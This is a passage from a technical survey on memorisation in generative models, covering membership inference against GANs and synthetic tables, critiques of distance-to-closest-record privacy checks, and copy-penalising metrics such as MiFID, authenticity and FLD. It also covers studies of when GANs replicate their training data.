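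| Model and data | Accuracy, single images | Accuracy, sets of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| GAN, Fashion-MNIST | 51.6% | 70% |
| GAN, CIFAR-10 | 51.3% | 65% |
| Variational autoencoder, Fashion-MNIST | 54.3% | 90% |
| Variational autoencoder, MNIST | 59.9% | 99.8% |

The higher accuracy on sets comes from adding up many small differences. If the images are independent, 51.6% accuracy on single images implies about 67% on sets of 100, and 54.3% implies about 89%, both close to the measured values. Set inference could help a regulator who suspects that a company trained a model on a particular dataset, but it gives little evidence about any one person in it.

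### Reconstruction error and calibration

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-Leaks*, score each record by its distance to the closest image the generator can make. Latent recovery uses the same distance to test a whole model. The attacker's access determines how closely they can search. An attacker with only samples takes the closest of 20,000 generated images. One who can choose the latent codes can search without gradients, and one who has the whole generator can use L-BFGS. For faces, Chen and colleagues add a penalty for latent codes of unusual length, which steers the search towards images that ordinary sampling could produce.

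Some images are easy for any generator to match, such as a plain face on a plain background. To correct for this, the attacker trains a reference GAN on separate data and subtracts its error:

$$L_{\text{cal}}(x)=L(x,\text{target GAN})-L(x,\text{reference GAN})$$

Suppose a training portrait with a busy background has an error of 0.30 on the target and 0.40 on the reference, while a plain held-out portrait has errors of 0.15 and 0.14. Without calibration, the held-out portrait looks more like a member because its error on the target is lower. Subtracting the reference error gives −0.10 for the training portrait and 0.01 for the held-out one, so the training portrait now correctly looks more like a member.

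The attack's success depends strongly on the size of the training set. The table gives the uncalibrated AUC against PGGAN, trained on CelebA portraits.

| Training images | Samples only | Whole generator |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 1,024 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2,048 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 4,096 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

Chen and colleagues also compared the main attacks on GANs trained on 20,000 portraits.

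| Attacker's access | Score | AUC, PGGAN | AUC, DCGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples only | Number of nearby samples | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Samples only | Discriminator of a new GAN | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Samples only | Calibrated reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Choice of latent codes | Calibrated reconstruction error | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Whole generator | Calibrated reconstruction error | 0.68 | 0.55 |
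| Original discriminator | Discriminator's output | 0.91 | 0.83 |

These comparisons seem to use an easier split of the data, which keeps all photographs of a person on the same side. For PGGAN with the whole generator, this split gave an uncalibrated AUC of 0.59, compared with 0.54 for a random split of photographs. Part of the attack's success may therefore come from detecting which people are in the training set rather than which photographs.

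The difference between attacks using the generator and those using the discriminator was even larger for hospital records. Against a WGAN-GP trained on 8,192 patients, an attack using the discriminator's output achieved an AUC of 0.98, while calibrated reconstruction with the whole generator achieved 0.59.

### Density relative to real data

Like distance to the training set, a count of nearby samples depends on how typical a record is as well as on copying. van Breugel, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data through Overfitting Detection*, correct for this with a method called DOMIAS. They fit one density model to the synthetic data and another to a reference set of real records from the same population, then score each record by the ratio:

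$$s(x)=\frac{p_G(x)}{p_R(x)}$$

A common record with a synthetic density of 0.30 and a real density of 0.28 scores 1.07. A rare one with densities of 0.03 and 0.01 scores 3, because the model produces records like it three times too often. The ratio also doesn't depend on the measurement scale, since replacing incomes with their logarithms rescales both densities at $x$ by the same factor.

Most of the DOMIAS paper's experiments used a variational autoencoder for tabular data, not a GAN. In the California housing experiments, the model was trained on as few as 500 rows, and the attacker had 10,000 synthetic rows and 10,000 reference rows. DOMIAS consistently had a higher AUC than the earlier attacks, mainly because of the reference data. With larger training sets, every attack's AUC fell to almost 0.5.

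DOMIAS was also tested on a dataset of about 40,000 heart-failure patients, with half of the test records drawn from the training set. Among the 20% of records that each attack scored highest, 86% were members for DOMIAS, compared with 75% for uncalibrated reconstruction error and 74% for counting nearby samples. DOMIAS was especially successful against the minority of patients who took a certain type of blood-pressure drug. Most of the other attacks made this group look safer than average.

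### Why a weak attack proves little

If a model treats training and held-out records alike, their scores have the same distribution. The TPR then equals the FPR at every threshold, and no attack can beat guessing. With equal numbers of training and held-out records, an attack's accuracy is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})$$

so accuracy above chance, beyond sampling error, shows that the model depends on its particular training records, provided that the two groups are a random split of the same data.

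A membership inference attack can succeed even when the discriminator's average score is the same for training and held-out images. For example, if the discriminator gives every training image 0.5 and gives held-out images 0.2 or 0.8 equally often, both averages are 0.5, but an attacker can separate the two groups perfectly. Shateri and colleagues therefore measure overfitting by how much the two distributions of discriminator outputs overlap.

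A failed attack shows only that one score, with one level of access, did not separate the candidates tested. The AUC for one PGGAN ranged from 0.52 to 0.91 depending on the attack. Van Breugel and colleagues warn against using even their own method to certify privacy. An attack can also fail because there are too few candidates. With 200 training and 200 held-out records, chance often moves the AUC by 0.03, so the experiment could easily miss a true value of 0.54.

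Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single record, can provide the guarantee that a failed attack cannot. Apart from a small allowance for failure, it ensures that every possible attack satisfies

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\epsilon}\,\text{FPR}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the privacy parameter. With $\epsilon=1$ and an FPR of 1%, the TPR cannot exceed 2.7%. When Chen and colleagues trained PGGAN this way, they had to add so little noise to keep the images good that $\epsilon$ was above $10^{10}$, which guarantees nothing. Even so, the AUC of their strongest attack fell from 0.68 to 0.59. A defence can thus weaken the known attacks without ruling out better ones.

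### The dispute over distance to the closest record

Organisations that publish synthetic tables, in which each row describes an invented person, often check them with a simpler measure, the distance to the closest record (DCR). This is the same nearest-neighbour distance used in the rank test. One common rule compares the 5th percentile of distances to the training set for synthetic rows and for held-out rows. The table passes if the percentile for synthetic rows is no lower.

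In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) tested whether synthetic tables that pass privacy checks such as distance to closest record (DCR) are safe from membership inference. For generators other than diffusion models, they measured the risk to each record separately. They trained 1,000 models per record, half with the record and half with a held-out record in its place, and used AUC to measure how well an attack could tell the two groups apart. Training the attack took another 1,000 models per record.

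In one experiment, a Bayesian network was trained on 1,000 rows of US census data. All of its synthetic tables passed the distance to closest record (DCR) test, yet the membership inference attack had an AUC of at least 0.6 for 200 of the 1,000 records and at least 0.8 for 54 of them.

The highest AUC for any record in these experiments was 0.94, in an attack on CTGAN, a GAN for tables. The record belonged to the only person in the census data whose native country was "Holland-Netherlands". When the training set included this person, 92% of the synthetic tables contained that value, and otherwise none did. Checking for the value alone would give an AUC of 0.96, slightly better than the learned attack. CTGAN had memorised this value without copying the row. The country is only one of 15 columns, so it hardly affects the distance between rows, and the synthetic rows with this value were not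 even the closest to the real record.

Yao and colleagues also attacked ten models of each of two kinds of diffusion model for tables. All the synthetic tables passed the DCR test. For one kind, an attacker with full access to the model identified more than 20% of the training records of every model without a false positive. But each test used only 200 held-out records, so the actual false positive rate could be as high as 1.5%.

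These results are strong evidence that a table can pass the DCR test and still expose individuals. Yao and colleagues also conclude that average DCR has no clear relation to risk, but the evidence is weaker in the diffusion experiments. The correlations between average DCR and attack success were 0.47, 0.11, 0.10 and −0.03. The largest has the wrong sign for a privacy measure, since tables further from the training data tended to leak more. With only ten tables per correlation, though, even 0.6 could be due to chance.

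The computation that membership attacks require helps explain why DCR is still used. *Quantifying Membership Disclosure Risk for Tabular Synthetic Data Using Kernel Density Estimators* (2026) considers a company that releases synthetic versions of billions of records every week and has no time to train many extra models for each release. It proposes estimating membership risk from nearest-neighbour distances instead. *Neighborhood Watch* (2026), however, cites earlier findings that DCR and similar measures are poor indicators of the true risk.

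Studies also use the name DCR for different measurements:

- *ReMIA* (2026) counts the training rows that are closer to a synthetic row than to any held-out row, and treats a share well above 50% as a leak.
- *Creation begins with understanding* (2026) counts the synthetic rows whose nearest real row is a training row, then subtracts the share expected from the sizes of the two sets. With an 80/20 split, a share of 83% gives a score of 0.03.
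- *Copula-Based Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares synthetic rows with random ones and passes any method that scores above 0.1, a threshold it describes as possibly arbitrary. Without held-out data as a baseline, this score cannot separate copying from an accurate model of the population.

Passing a distance to closest record (DCR) test is even weaker evidence against memorisation when the generator is designed to pass. *TabKDE* (2026) measures the distances between random halves of the training data and generates rows that vary on the same scale, so its design partly ensures a normal-looking DCR.

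*CoRTeC* (2026) reports DCR alongside four membership attacks and adds a positive control that treats 900 real training rows as synthetic. If the attacks detect these planted copies, a result near chance on the actual synthetic table at least rules out copying on that scale.

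## Single scores that penalise copying

A ranking used to judge a competition or choose between many versions of a model should put generators that output noise and generators that copy their training data near the bottom. A test for copying is not enough, because a generator that outputs pure static passes it, and neither is FID, because a generator that reproduces its training set gets an excellent score. Jiralerspong and colleagues list three qualities that such a ranking should reward: fidelity (the samples look real), diversity (they cover the range of the real data) and novelty (they are not copies). Combining them in one number means deciding how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another.

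### FID with a memorisation penalty

Bai, Raffel and Lin (2021), in *On Training Sample Memorization*, designed the memorisation-informed FID, or MiFID, for a public contest on the machine-learning platform Kaggle. It multiplies FID by a penalty for closeness to the training set. Let $S_g$ and $S_t$ be the features of the generated and training images. The memorisation distance is

$$s = \frac{1}{|S_g|}\sum_{x\in S_g}\min_{t\in S_t}\big(1-\cos(x,t)\big)$$

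where $\cos(x,t)$ is the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors. An exact copy has a distance of 0. The penalty applies only below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{MiFID} = \begin{cases}\text{FID}/(s+\epsilon) & \text{if } s<\tau\\ \text{FID} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.2 and a model has an FID of 40. If $s$ is 0.3, the score stays at 40, and if $s$ is 0.1, it rises to 400. The penalty starts abruptly at $\tau$, since a distance of 0.201 gives a score of 40 and a distance of 0.199 gives 201.

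Entrants received 20,579 photographs of dogs and had to generate 10,000 new images, at 64 × 64 pixels, within nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access. The five best teams won $2,000 each. During the contest, the organisers used Inception features to compute a public score. For the final ranking, they used a private score computed with another network, NASNet, and extra dog photographs, so that entrants could not tune their models to it. In two months, 924 teams made 11,192 submissions.

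Bai and colleagues then read the code of the 1,000 best submissions. Many entrants had memorised the training set on purpose, and their methods varied in sophistication:

- Some cropped, blended or added noise to the training photographs.
- Some trained a network to map each of a list of inputs to one training photograph.
- Some passed the training photographs through an autoencoder, whose slight compression helped to avoid the penalty.
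- Some built a "memorisation GAN". They trained its discriminator on training photographs alone, so that it learned to recognise them, then froze it and trained the generator to satisfy it.

The memorisation GANs reached top-tier FID scores, and entrants argued at length about whether the rules should allow them. The organisers banned them.

The organisers relied on reviewers as well as MiFID to decide these cases. They chose $\tau$ after the contest closed, using submissions they had already labelled as honest or not, and the two groups still overlapped slightly. Honest entrants could appeal, and reviewers looked for cheats whose images had escaped the penalty. MiFID made this review about five times faster. Bai and colleagues recommend it as a screening tool for competitions, and don't propose it as a general replacement for FID.

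Bai and colleagues also found a correlation above 0.95 between FID and memorisation distance among 500 honest submissions, and concluded that unintentional memorisation is common. The correlation alone doesn't establish this. Poor images lie far from all real dogs, so better models will produce images closer to the training photographs even if they copy nothing. Bai and colleagues reply that the correlation stayed high among the top 100 submissions, whose quality people could barely tell apart. Measuring the distance to held-out dogs as well would have shown whether the models were copying, but MiFID has no such baseline.

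Later work on BigGAN supports the idea of a threshold distance, below which coming closer to a training image no longer makes a sample look better. In 2022, Bai and colleagues sorted 5,000 generated CIFAR-10 images by their distance to the training set. Quality visibly fell from the closest images to the furthest, but there was no perceptible difference within the closest fifth.

The contest rankings depended heavily on the choice of feature network. Among the 500 honest submissions, switching from Inception to NASNet changed a submission's FID rank by an average of 95 places, and only one submission was in the top five under both networks.

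### Precision, recall and authenticity

Other researchers report the three qualities separately. Precision is the share of generated samples that fall where real data occur, and recall is the share of real data that fall where the model produces samples. A common way to estimate precision is to draw a ball around each real point, just large enough to reach its $k$-th nearest real neighbour, and calculate the share of generated points that fall inside at least one ball. Recall is estimated the same way with the two sets swapped. With real points at 0, 1 and 3 and $k=1$, the balls have radii of 1, 1 and 2 and cover everything from −1 to 5. A generated point at 4.9 counts as realistic because the isolated point at 3 has a large ball.

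Alaa, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?*, refine precision and recall. Their $\alpha$-precision is the share of generated samples inside the smallest region that holds a share $\alpha$ of the real data, and $\beta$-recall is the share of real samples inside the smallest region that holds a share $\beta$ of the generated data. If the two distributions match, these measures equal $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For example, half of the generated samples lie in the region that holds the most typical half of the real data. The researchers prove that only a perfect model achieves this for all values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. But a model that has stored a large training set comes very close, so they add a third measure, authenticity.

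They treat the generator as a mixture. With probability $A$ it invents a sample, and otherwise it returns a training example with a little noise. To estimate $A$, the tester finds the training point $t^*$ closest to each generated point $g$ and labels $g$ a copy if

$$d(g,t^*) \le \min_{t\ne t^*} d(t^*,t)$$

that is, if $g$ is at least as close to $t^*$ as any other training point is. Authenticity is the share of samples that escape this label.

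With training points at 0, 1 and 3, the rule labels a sample at 0.4 a copy, because it is 0.4 from the training point 0, which is 1 from its own nearest neighbour. It labels a sample at 5.5 authentic, because it is 2.5 from the training point 3, which is 2 from its own nearest neighbour. The rule can therefore label fresh real data as copies, since they often fall close to training points, and accept a bad sample that is far from all of them.

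Even a perfect model therefore scores well below 100%. For smooth data in two dimensions, a fresh point meets the condition for a copy about 62% of the time. In their five-cluster example, Stein and colleagues found that fresh samples from the true distribution had an authenticity of 41%. On CIFAR-10, real test images scored 72%, lower than all 13 generative models they tried, which ranged from 77% to 94%.

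Alaa and colleagues report an authenticity of 0.4 for a GAN trained on Brazilian COVID-19 records, which they interpret as meaning that 60% of patients may have had personal information exposed. Without the score for held-out patients, nobody can tell how much of that 60% reflects closeness that would occur without copying.

Large differences between models are more informative. Alaa and colleagues rescored the 16 entries in a 2020 competition to generate intensive-care records. The winning entry, which simply added Gaussian noise to real records, had competitive precision and recall but one of the lowest authenticity scores.

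### Feature Likelihood Divergence

The Feature Likelihood Divergence, or FLD, of Jiralerspong and colleagues returns to the oldest check for overfitting, the likelihood of held-out data. It resembles the early estimates that placed a Gaussian on every generated sample, except that each Gaussian has its own width. The tester follows four steps:

1. Map all images to a feature space, usually that of DINOv2.
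2. Centre a Gaussian on each generated sample $g_j$, with width $\sigma_j$.
3. Choose the widths that give the *training* images the highest likelihood.
4. Compute the likelihood of the *held-out* images under the result.

With $m$ generated samples and $d$ features, the density and the score are

$$p_\sigma(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m \mathcal N\big(\varphi(x);\,\varphi(g_j),\,\sigma_j^2 I\big), \qquad \text{FLD} = -\frac{100}{d}\,\overline{\log p_{\hat\sigma}(x_{\text{held-out}})} - C$$

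where the bar denotes an average and the constant $C$ makes the score of an ideal generator zero. Lower is better.

The third step penalises copying. With one feature, one training point at 0, one held-out point at 0.4 and a single generated sample, the width that maximises the training likelihood is the distance from the sample to the training point. If the sample is at 0.5, the width is 0.5 and the held-out density is 0.78. If the sample is a near-copy at 0.01, the width shrinks to 0.01, which puts the held-out point 39 widths away and reduces its density to about $10^{-329}$. Before subtracting $C$, the score is about 25 for the sample at 0.5 and about 75,700 for the near-copy.

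With thousands of samples, the Gaussians around original samples still cover the held-out data, so a few copies worsen the FLD score far less. Jiralerspong and colleagues varied blur, repetition and copying in pairs and found that fidelity affected FLD most, then diversity, then novelty. The score became extremely bad only when every sample was a copy. They defend this ranking by arguing that a model that sometimes copies can still be useful, whereas one that makes poor images cannot, though someone worried about privacy may rank novelty higher.

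They therefore also report a gap, the FLD on training images minus the FLD on held-out images, and call a negative gap overfitting. Their CIFAR-10 results show that the gap depends strongly on the features used. PFGM++ and iDDPM are diffusion-type models, and the others are GANs.

| Model | Gap, DINOv2 features | Gap, Inception features |
|---|---|---|
| PFGM++ | −0.35 | 0.06 |
| iDDPM | −0.33 | −0.03 |
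| StyleGAN-XL | −0.23 | 0.13 |
| StyleGAN2-ADA | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| BigGAN | −0.05 | 0.14 |

For three of the five models, whether the gap indicates overfitting depends on the choice of network. Even a perfect model should have a slightly negative gap, because the tester fits the widths to the training images, not the held-out ones.

### The ratio rule and duplicated images

Many recent papers on diffusion models skip the combined score and report the share of samples that look like copies. Gegenfurtner, Jacobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Memorisation in Generative Models via Riemannian Bayesian Inference*, call a sample memorised if it is much closer to one training point than to all others:

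$$d_1^2 \le c\,d_2^2$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are its distances to the nearest and second-nearest training points, and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026) uses the distances without squaring and sets the limit at $d_1/d_2<1/3$. For the training points 0, 1 and 3, a sample at 0.1 has a ratio of 0.11 and counts as memorised, while one at 0.4 has a ratio of 0.67 and does not.

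The ratio adjusts for how crowded each region is, but its false-alarm rate depends on the dimension of the data. If the data are smooth with $k$ intrinsic dimensions, a perfect model's samples fall below a ratio of $r$ with probability about $r^k$. For a limit of 1/3, this probability is 11% in two dimensions and 0.002% in ten. False alarms are therefore rare for photographs. However, a paper that uses a looser limit will report more copies from the same model.

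Duplicates in the training set are a more serious problem. If the set contains the point 0 twice, a sample at 0.1 is equally far from both, so its ratio is 1 and the rule misses it. The authenticity rule also misses noisy copies of duplicates, because each duplicate has a neighbour at distance zero and no noisy copy can be closer. Generators copy duplicated images especially often, so both rules fail where copying is most likely. Jiralerspong and colleagues found that all the models they examined on CIFAR-10 produced near-copies, in particular of one car that appears several times in the training set.

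*Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching* (2026) deals with this by removing near-duplicates from ImageNet before searching, and then flags samples with $1.82\,d_1<d_2$. This requires a second threshold to define what counts as a duplicate. Stein and colleagues instead used a calibrated distance, which compares $d_1$ with the distances to a larger group of neighbours. For CIFAR-10 they used 50 neighbours, so four duplicates hardly change the average. For ImageNet they used three because each class has few images, and a group that small gives much less protection against duplicates.

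### Metrics against human judges

Stein and colleagues made the broadest comparison of such scores. They generated 100,000 images from each of 41 models trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, bedrooms or faces, and computed 17 metrics with features from nine networks. They also paid more than 1,000 people to judge whether single images were real or generated, and collected 207,000 answers. The table shows how often people were wrong about the most convincing model of each type; guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

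| Training data | Best GAN | Best diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 21% | 33% |
| Bedrooms | 22% | 39% |

On faces, GANs and diffusion models did not differ significantly. FID still often ranked GANs higher. On ImageNet, StyleGAN-XL had a better (lower) FID than LDM, a diffusion model (2.5 against 4.0), yet LDM fooled people twice as often (31% against 15%). The same formula with DINOv2 features instead of Inception's gave 150 for StyleGAN-XL and 82 for LDM, which agrees with the human judges. Stein and colleagues traced the disagreement largely to Inception, which on portraits typically responded to parts of the picture other than the face. They checked that diffusion models had not gained realism by giving up variety, and recommended replacing Inception with DINOv2 in all such metrics.

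Precision and recall are not easy to interpret, even with better features. With strong guidance, the diffusion model DiT had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.60, compared with 0.95 and 0.94 for real validation images.

The memorisation scores did worse. Stein and colleagues found that authenticity, like $C_T$, hardly changed when they replaced the training set with unseen test images, and they concluded that it mostly reflects image quality. They also examined an early version of FLD's overfitting measure, the percentage of overfitted Gaussians. In the five-cluster example, this percentage was 60% for the true distribution and 90% for replayed training points, but on CIFAR-10 it did not track the share of copied images. They advised searching for copies with the calibrated distance and looking at the results, although this takes labour and tuning.

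Jiralerspong and colleagues adopted DINOv2 after this study. *PALATE* (2025) proposes another combined score, on the grounds that FLD requires a lot of computation on large, complex datasets. *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026), a study of generated brain and body scans, found that FID and MMD still improve as the number of copies in a generated set increases. It recommends reporting a separate memorisation score alongside them.

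### Exact, altered and occasional copies

All four approaches react strongly to a model that returns only exact copies. MiFID divides FID by almost zero, authenticity falls to 0%, FLD becomes very large and the ratio rule flags every sample. However, MiFID fails if the generated set reproduces the whole reference set, because FID is then exactly zero and multiplying it by the penalty still gives zero. The contest avoided this by asking for fewer images than the training set contained and adding new photographs to the private score.

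The methods differ in how well they detect altered copies. Jiralerspong and colleagues gradually replaced PFGM++ samples with training images, after applying the same transformation, such as blurring or cropping, to both. The FLD gap detected the copies under every transformation, though less clearly under large ones. $C_T$ missed copies under the largest transformations. Authenticity fell as copies were added, but never far enough to indicate overfitting. The memorisation index for medical scans identified individual copies almost perfectly after changes in noise or brightness (AUC near 1) and less well after geometric changes (AUC above 0.72). *SolidMark* (2025) distinguishes pixel-level memorisation from reconstructive memorisation, in which a model reproduces the content of a training image but not its exact pixels. A ratio of pixel distances will usually miss reconstructive memorisation.

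Suppose a model copies 2% of the time and otherwise produces new images. The rough calculations below assume a memorisation distance of 0.3 without the copies and a threshold of 0.2 for MiFID; an authenticity of 72%; and 1,000 features for FLD.

| Score | Effect of 2% exact copies |
|---|---|
| MiFID | Distance falls from 0.300 to 0.294, so no penalty |
| Authenticity | Falls from 72% to 70.6% |
| FLD | Rises by about 0.002 |
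| Ratio rule | Flags about 2% of samples, plus false alarms |

MiFID would impose no penalty until a third of the samples were copies. FLD would change by far less than the difference of 1.0 between PFGM++ and StyleGAN-XL on CIFAR-10, although losing some distinct samples would add a little to the change. The narrowest of FLD's fitted Gaussians can still indicate which individual samples are most likely to be copies.

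Majhi and Bagchi measured how much averaging can hide, using 61 images that the diffusion model Stable Diffusion is known to have memorised. They generated 12 pictures for each, measured their similarity to the original, and compared the results with those for images the model had not memorised. With the expected share of false discoveries limited to 5%, they confirmed about 35 of the 61 using the median similarity of the 12 pictures, and about 46 using the highest.

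## When GANs copy: dataset size, model size and comparison with diffusion models

The clearest evidence about when GANs copy comes from experiments that train the same type of GAN on datasets of increasing size. Webster and colleagues' latent recovery search found no overfitting in GANs, but they trained all their face GANs on 26,000 portraits. In *When Do GANs Replicate?*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021) included smaller sets. They trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2, using each model's standard training procedure, on random subsets of three collections: 200 to 8,000 celebrity portraits, 200 to 30,000 bedrooms and 1,000 to 8,189 flowers.

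Feng and colleagues drew 1,024 images from each generator and counted an image as a copy if its pixel distance to the nearest training image was below 8,000. This was the loosest cut-off that agreed with human judgement. Pixel distance misses shifted and mirrored copies, but they preferred a measure that undercounts because they wanted to show that GANs do copy.

Both GANs produced near-exact copies when the training set was small, and the share of copies fell as the set grew. With 1,000 flower images and a looser distance cut-off of 10,000, about 90% of BigGAN's images and 63% of StyleGAN2's counted as copies. The experiment had no held-out baseline, but chance matches cannot explain the decline. They would have become more common as the training set grew, because a new image would have been more likely to fall within a fixed distance of some training image.

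The supplement, *When does GAN replicate?* (2021), reports that both GANs also copied when trained on all of MNIST. The missing baseline is a bigger problem for MNIST, because new handwritten digits often lie very close to training digits.

### Predicting the share of copies

Feng and colleagues related copying to the intrinsic dimension of the training set, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary. If $T_j(x)$ is the distance from image $x$ to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate $\hat m_k(x)$ comes from

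$$\frac{1}{\hat m_k(x)} = \frac{\ln\big(T_k(x)/T_1(x)\big)+\dots+\ln\big(T_k(x)/T_{k-1}(x)\big)}{k-1}$$

In many dimensions, an image's neighbours are all almost equally far away, so the logarithms are small and the estimate is large. Averaging the estimate over all images and over $k$ from 10 to 20 gives the dimension $\mu$ of the set, which was 11.9 for 200 portraits and 23.3 for 8,000.

They then fitted two curves, one for the percentage of copies $P$ and one for the number of training images $n$:

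$$P = a^{\,b\mu-c}, \qquad n = A\,e^{\beta\mu}$$

Eliminating $\mu$ gives

$$P = a^{-c}\left(\frac{n}{A}\right)^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = -\frac{b\ln a}{\beta}$$

Feng and colleagues describe copying as decaying exponentially with dataset size, but this is a power law, which falls much more slowly. Suppose 40% of outputs are copies with 1,000 training images and 20% with 2,000. The power law predicts 5% with 8,000 images, while exponential decay would predict 0.3%. (The published values of $a$, $b$ and $c$ give practically zero copying at the measured dimensions, so the fits must have used rescaled ones. A linear rescaling would still give a power law.)

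The curves matched the data well, with an $R^2$ of at least 0.85, but each had three free parameters and was fitted to at most five dataset sizes. A stronger test was to predict the curve for one GAN and collection from its smallest subset alone, taking $a$ and $c$ from the other curves. The median error was 2.4 percentage points using the dimension and 4.6 using the size.

Someone building a dataset would instead want to predict how many images are needed to keep copying below some level. The median error for this prediction was about 1,600 images, but for BigGAN it was 22,000 on portraits and almost 15 million on bedrooms. Once copying is rare, the curve is nearly flat, so a tiny change in the copying percentage corresponds to an enormous change in dataset size.

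Image quality is a poor guide to whether a GAN is copying. In three of the six combinations of GAN and dataset, people rated the images highly at the dataset sizes where the GAN copied, lower at intermediate sizes, and highly again at the largest sizes.

A small training set does not always lead to copying. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) trained a mixture of three generators and three discriminators on 1,024-dimensional data from three Gaussians. With fewer training points, the samples lay further from the training set because the GAN had learned less.

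### How a generator can copy images it never sees

The generator receives only gradients from the discriminator, but those gradients carry information about the training images. If the discriminator's output peaks sharply at each training image, following the gradient moves a generated image towards one of those training images.

Nagarajan, Raffel and Goodfellow (2018), in *Theoretical Insights into Memorization in GANs*, asked how much training this would take. They treat copying as a task that the generator has to learn. Suppose it already returns training images for all the latent codes used in training. It will copy in normal use only if it also does so for new codes. With $m$ training images and $M$ latent codes, they prove two results under certain regularity conditions:

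- The standard way of proving that the behaviour extends to new codes leaves an error of at least order $m/M$. A guarantee of this kind therefore needs at least as many codes as training images, up to a constant.
- The share of new codes that do not give a near-copy is at most of order $m/\sqrt M$, leaving out other factors. More training therefore strengthens the guarantee that the generator copies.

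By contrast, they argue that a generator could learn to produce realistic new images without needing more codes as the training set grows. That would make copying harder than producing new images. However, the first result limits only what one method of proof can guarantee, and a generator might copy without that guarantee.

One toy experiment used a GAN trained on seven points with a fixed set of latent codes. When the set was small, the generator reproduced the seven points for those codes, but its outputs for new codes formed a single blob covering all seven. With more training codes, the outputs for new codes formed a ring, and with about 50,000 they formed the seven points.

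That is about 7,000 codes per training point. At the same rate, memorising 1,000 images would take about 7 million codes, and memorising 50,000 would take about 360 million. A BigGAN trained for 100,000 steps with a batch size of 64 uses 6.4 million codes. The estimate fits the finding that GANs copy heavily when trained on about a thousand images and much less when trained on tens of thousands, although extrapolating from seven points to photographs is very rough.

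Nagarajan and colleagues suggest either avoiding very long training or drawing the training codes from a fixed set that is not too large. With the second remedy, the generator may still return training images for the fixed codes. Random sampling would almost never produce these images, but a latent search might find them.

In theory, longer training can also lead to memorisation. Bai and colleagues' 2022 paper on memorisation rejection cites a proof by Yang and E that the distribution a GAN learns eventually either diverges or converges to the training set. Stopping training before that happens can give a good approximation of the real distribution.

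### When the discriminator overfits

With little data, the discriminator often memorises the training images and the generator gets worse without copying them. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of 70,000 face photographs. Training began the same way at every subset size, but FID eventually stopped improving and started to rise, and this happened sooner with fewer images.

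At the same time, the discriminator's outputs for training and generated images drifted apart, and it treated held-out photographs more and more like generated ones. Karras and colleagues measure the effect by

$$r_v = \frac{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{held-out}}]}{\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{train}}]-\mathbb{E}[D_{\text{generated}}]}$$

where each term is the discriminator's average output on one set. If the averages are 2 for training images, −1 for held-out images and −2 for generated ones, $r_v$ is 0.75. A value of 0 means no overfitting, and 1 means the discriminator treats new photographs exactly like generated images.

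They found that an overfitted discriminator relied on only a few features, so the generator could produce nonsensical images. Making the discriminator smaller did not prevent overfitting and generally made the results worse.

Their remedy, adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), applies random alterations, such as rotations and colour changes, to both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. It alters images more often when the discriminator shows signs of overfitting. As long as each alteration is skipped often enough, the generator still learns to produce unaltered images. The table gives the median FID over three runs, measured against the whole face collection; lower is better.

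| Training images | StyleGAN2 | With ADA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.2 | 21.3 |
| 5,000 | 49.7 | 11.0 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 | 8.1 |
| 30,000 | 12.3 | 5.5 |
| 70,000 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| 140,000 (with mirrored copies) | 3.7 | 3.8 |

These results show that augmentation makes the discriminator's feedback more useful, but not that it prevents copying. Bai and colleagues compared three GANs on CIFAR-10 using $C_T$, the data-copying score based on distances to the training set. BigGAN with a similar form of augmentation had the most negative score, which indicates the most copying. It also had the best FID, and better images tend to lie closer to real ones, so the score does not prove that augmentation causes copying. The comparison does show that correcting the discriminator's overfitting does not move a generator's samples farther from the training set.

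### Rejecting near-copies during training

Bai and colleagues tried to reduce copying directly. Once a generated image is close enough to a training image, moving it closer no longer makes it look better, so they stop training the generator on it. Each generator update has three steps:

1. Generate an image from a random latent code.
2. Find its distance to the nearest training image, using the cosine between Inception features.
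3. If the distance is below a threshold $\tau$, discard the image and draw another code. Otherwise, use it to update the generator.

The discriminator still trains on all generated images, and nothing is rejected once training is over.

With BigGAN on CIFAR-10, thresholds $\tau$ up to 0.13 brought $C_T$ closer to zero with almost no increase in FID. Higher thresholds further reduced the closeness of generated images to training images but made image quality worse, and $C_T$ was still negative at 0.16. The extra searches made training take up to twice as long. A suggested starting point for $\tau$ is the average distance between a training image and its nearest neighbour in the training set, which was 0.15.

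The method mainly affected the classes with the most negative scores, such as cars and ships, and hardly changed the others. The improvement also appeared with features from other networks, so it was not just an artefact of Inception's features.

The absolute scores are less certain. The main comparison used CIFAR-10.1 as the held-out set, and kernel tests can distinguish its photographs from CIFAR-10's. The original test set has the opposite problem, since it contains near-duplicates of training images. Scores rose with the threshold with either set. But $C_T$ measures average closeness, and without a count of near-exact copies, the number that rejection removed is unknown.

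### GANs against diffusion models

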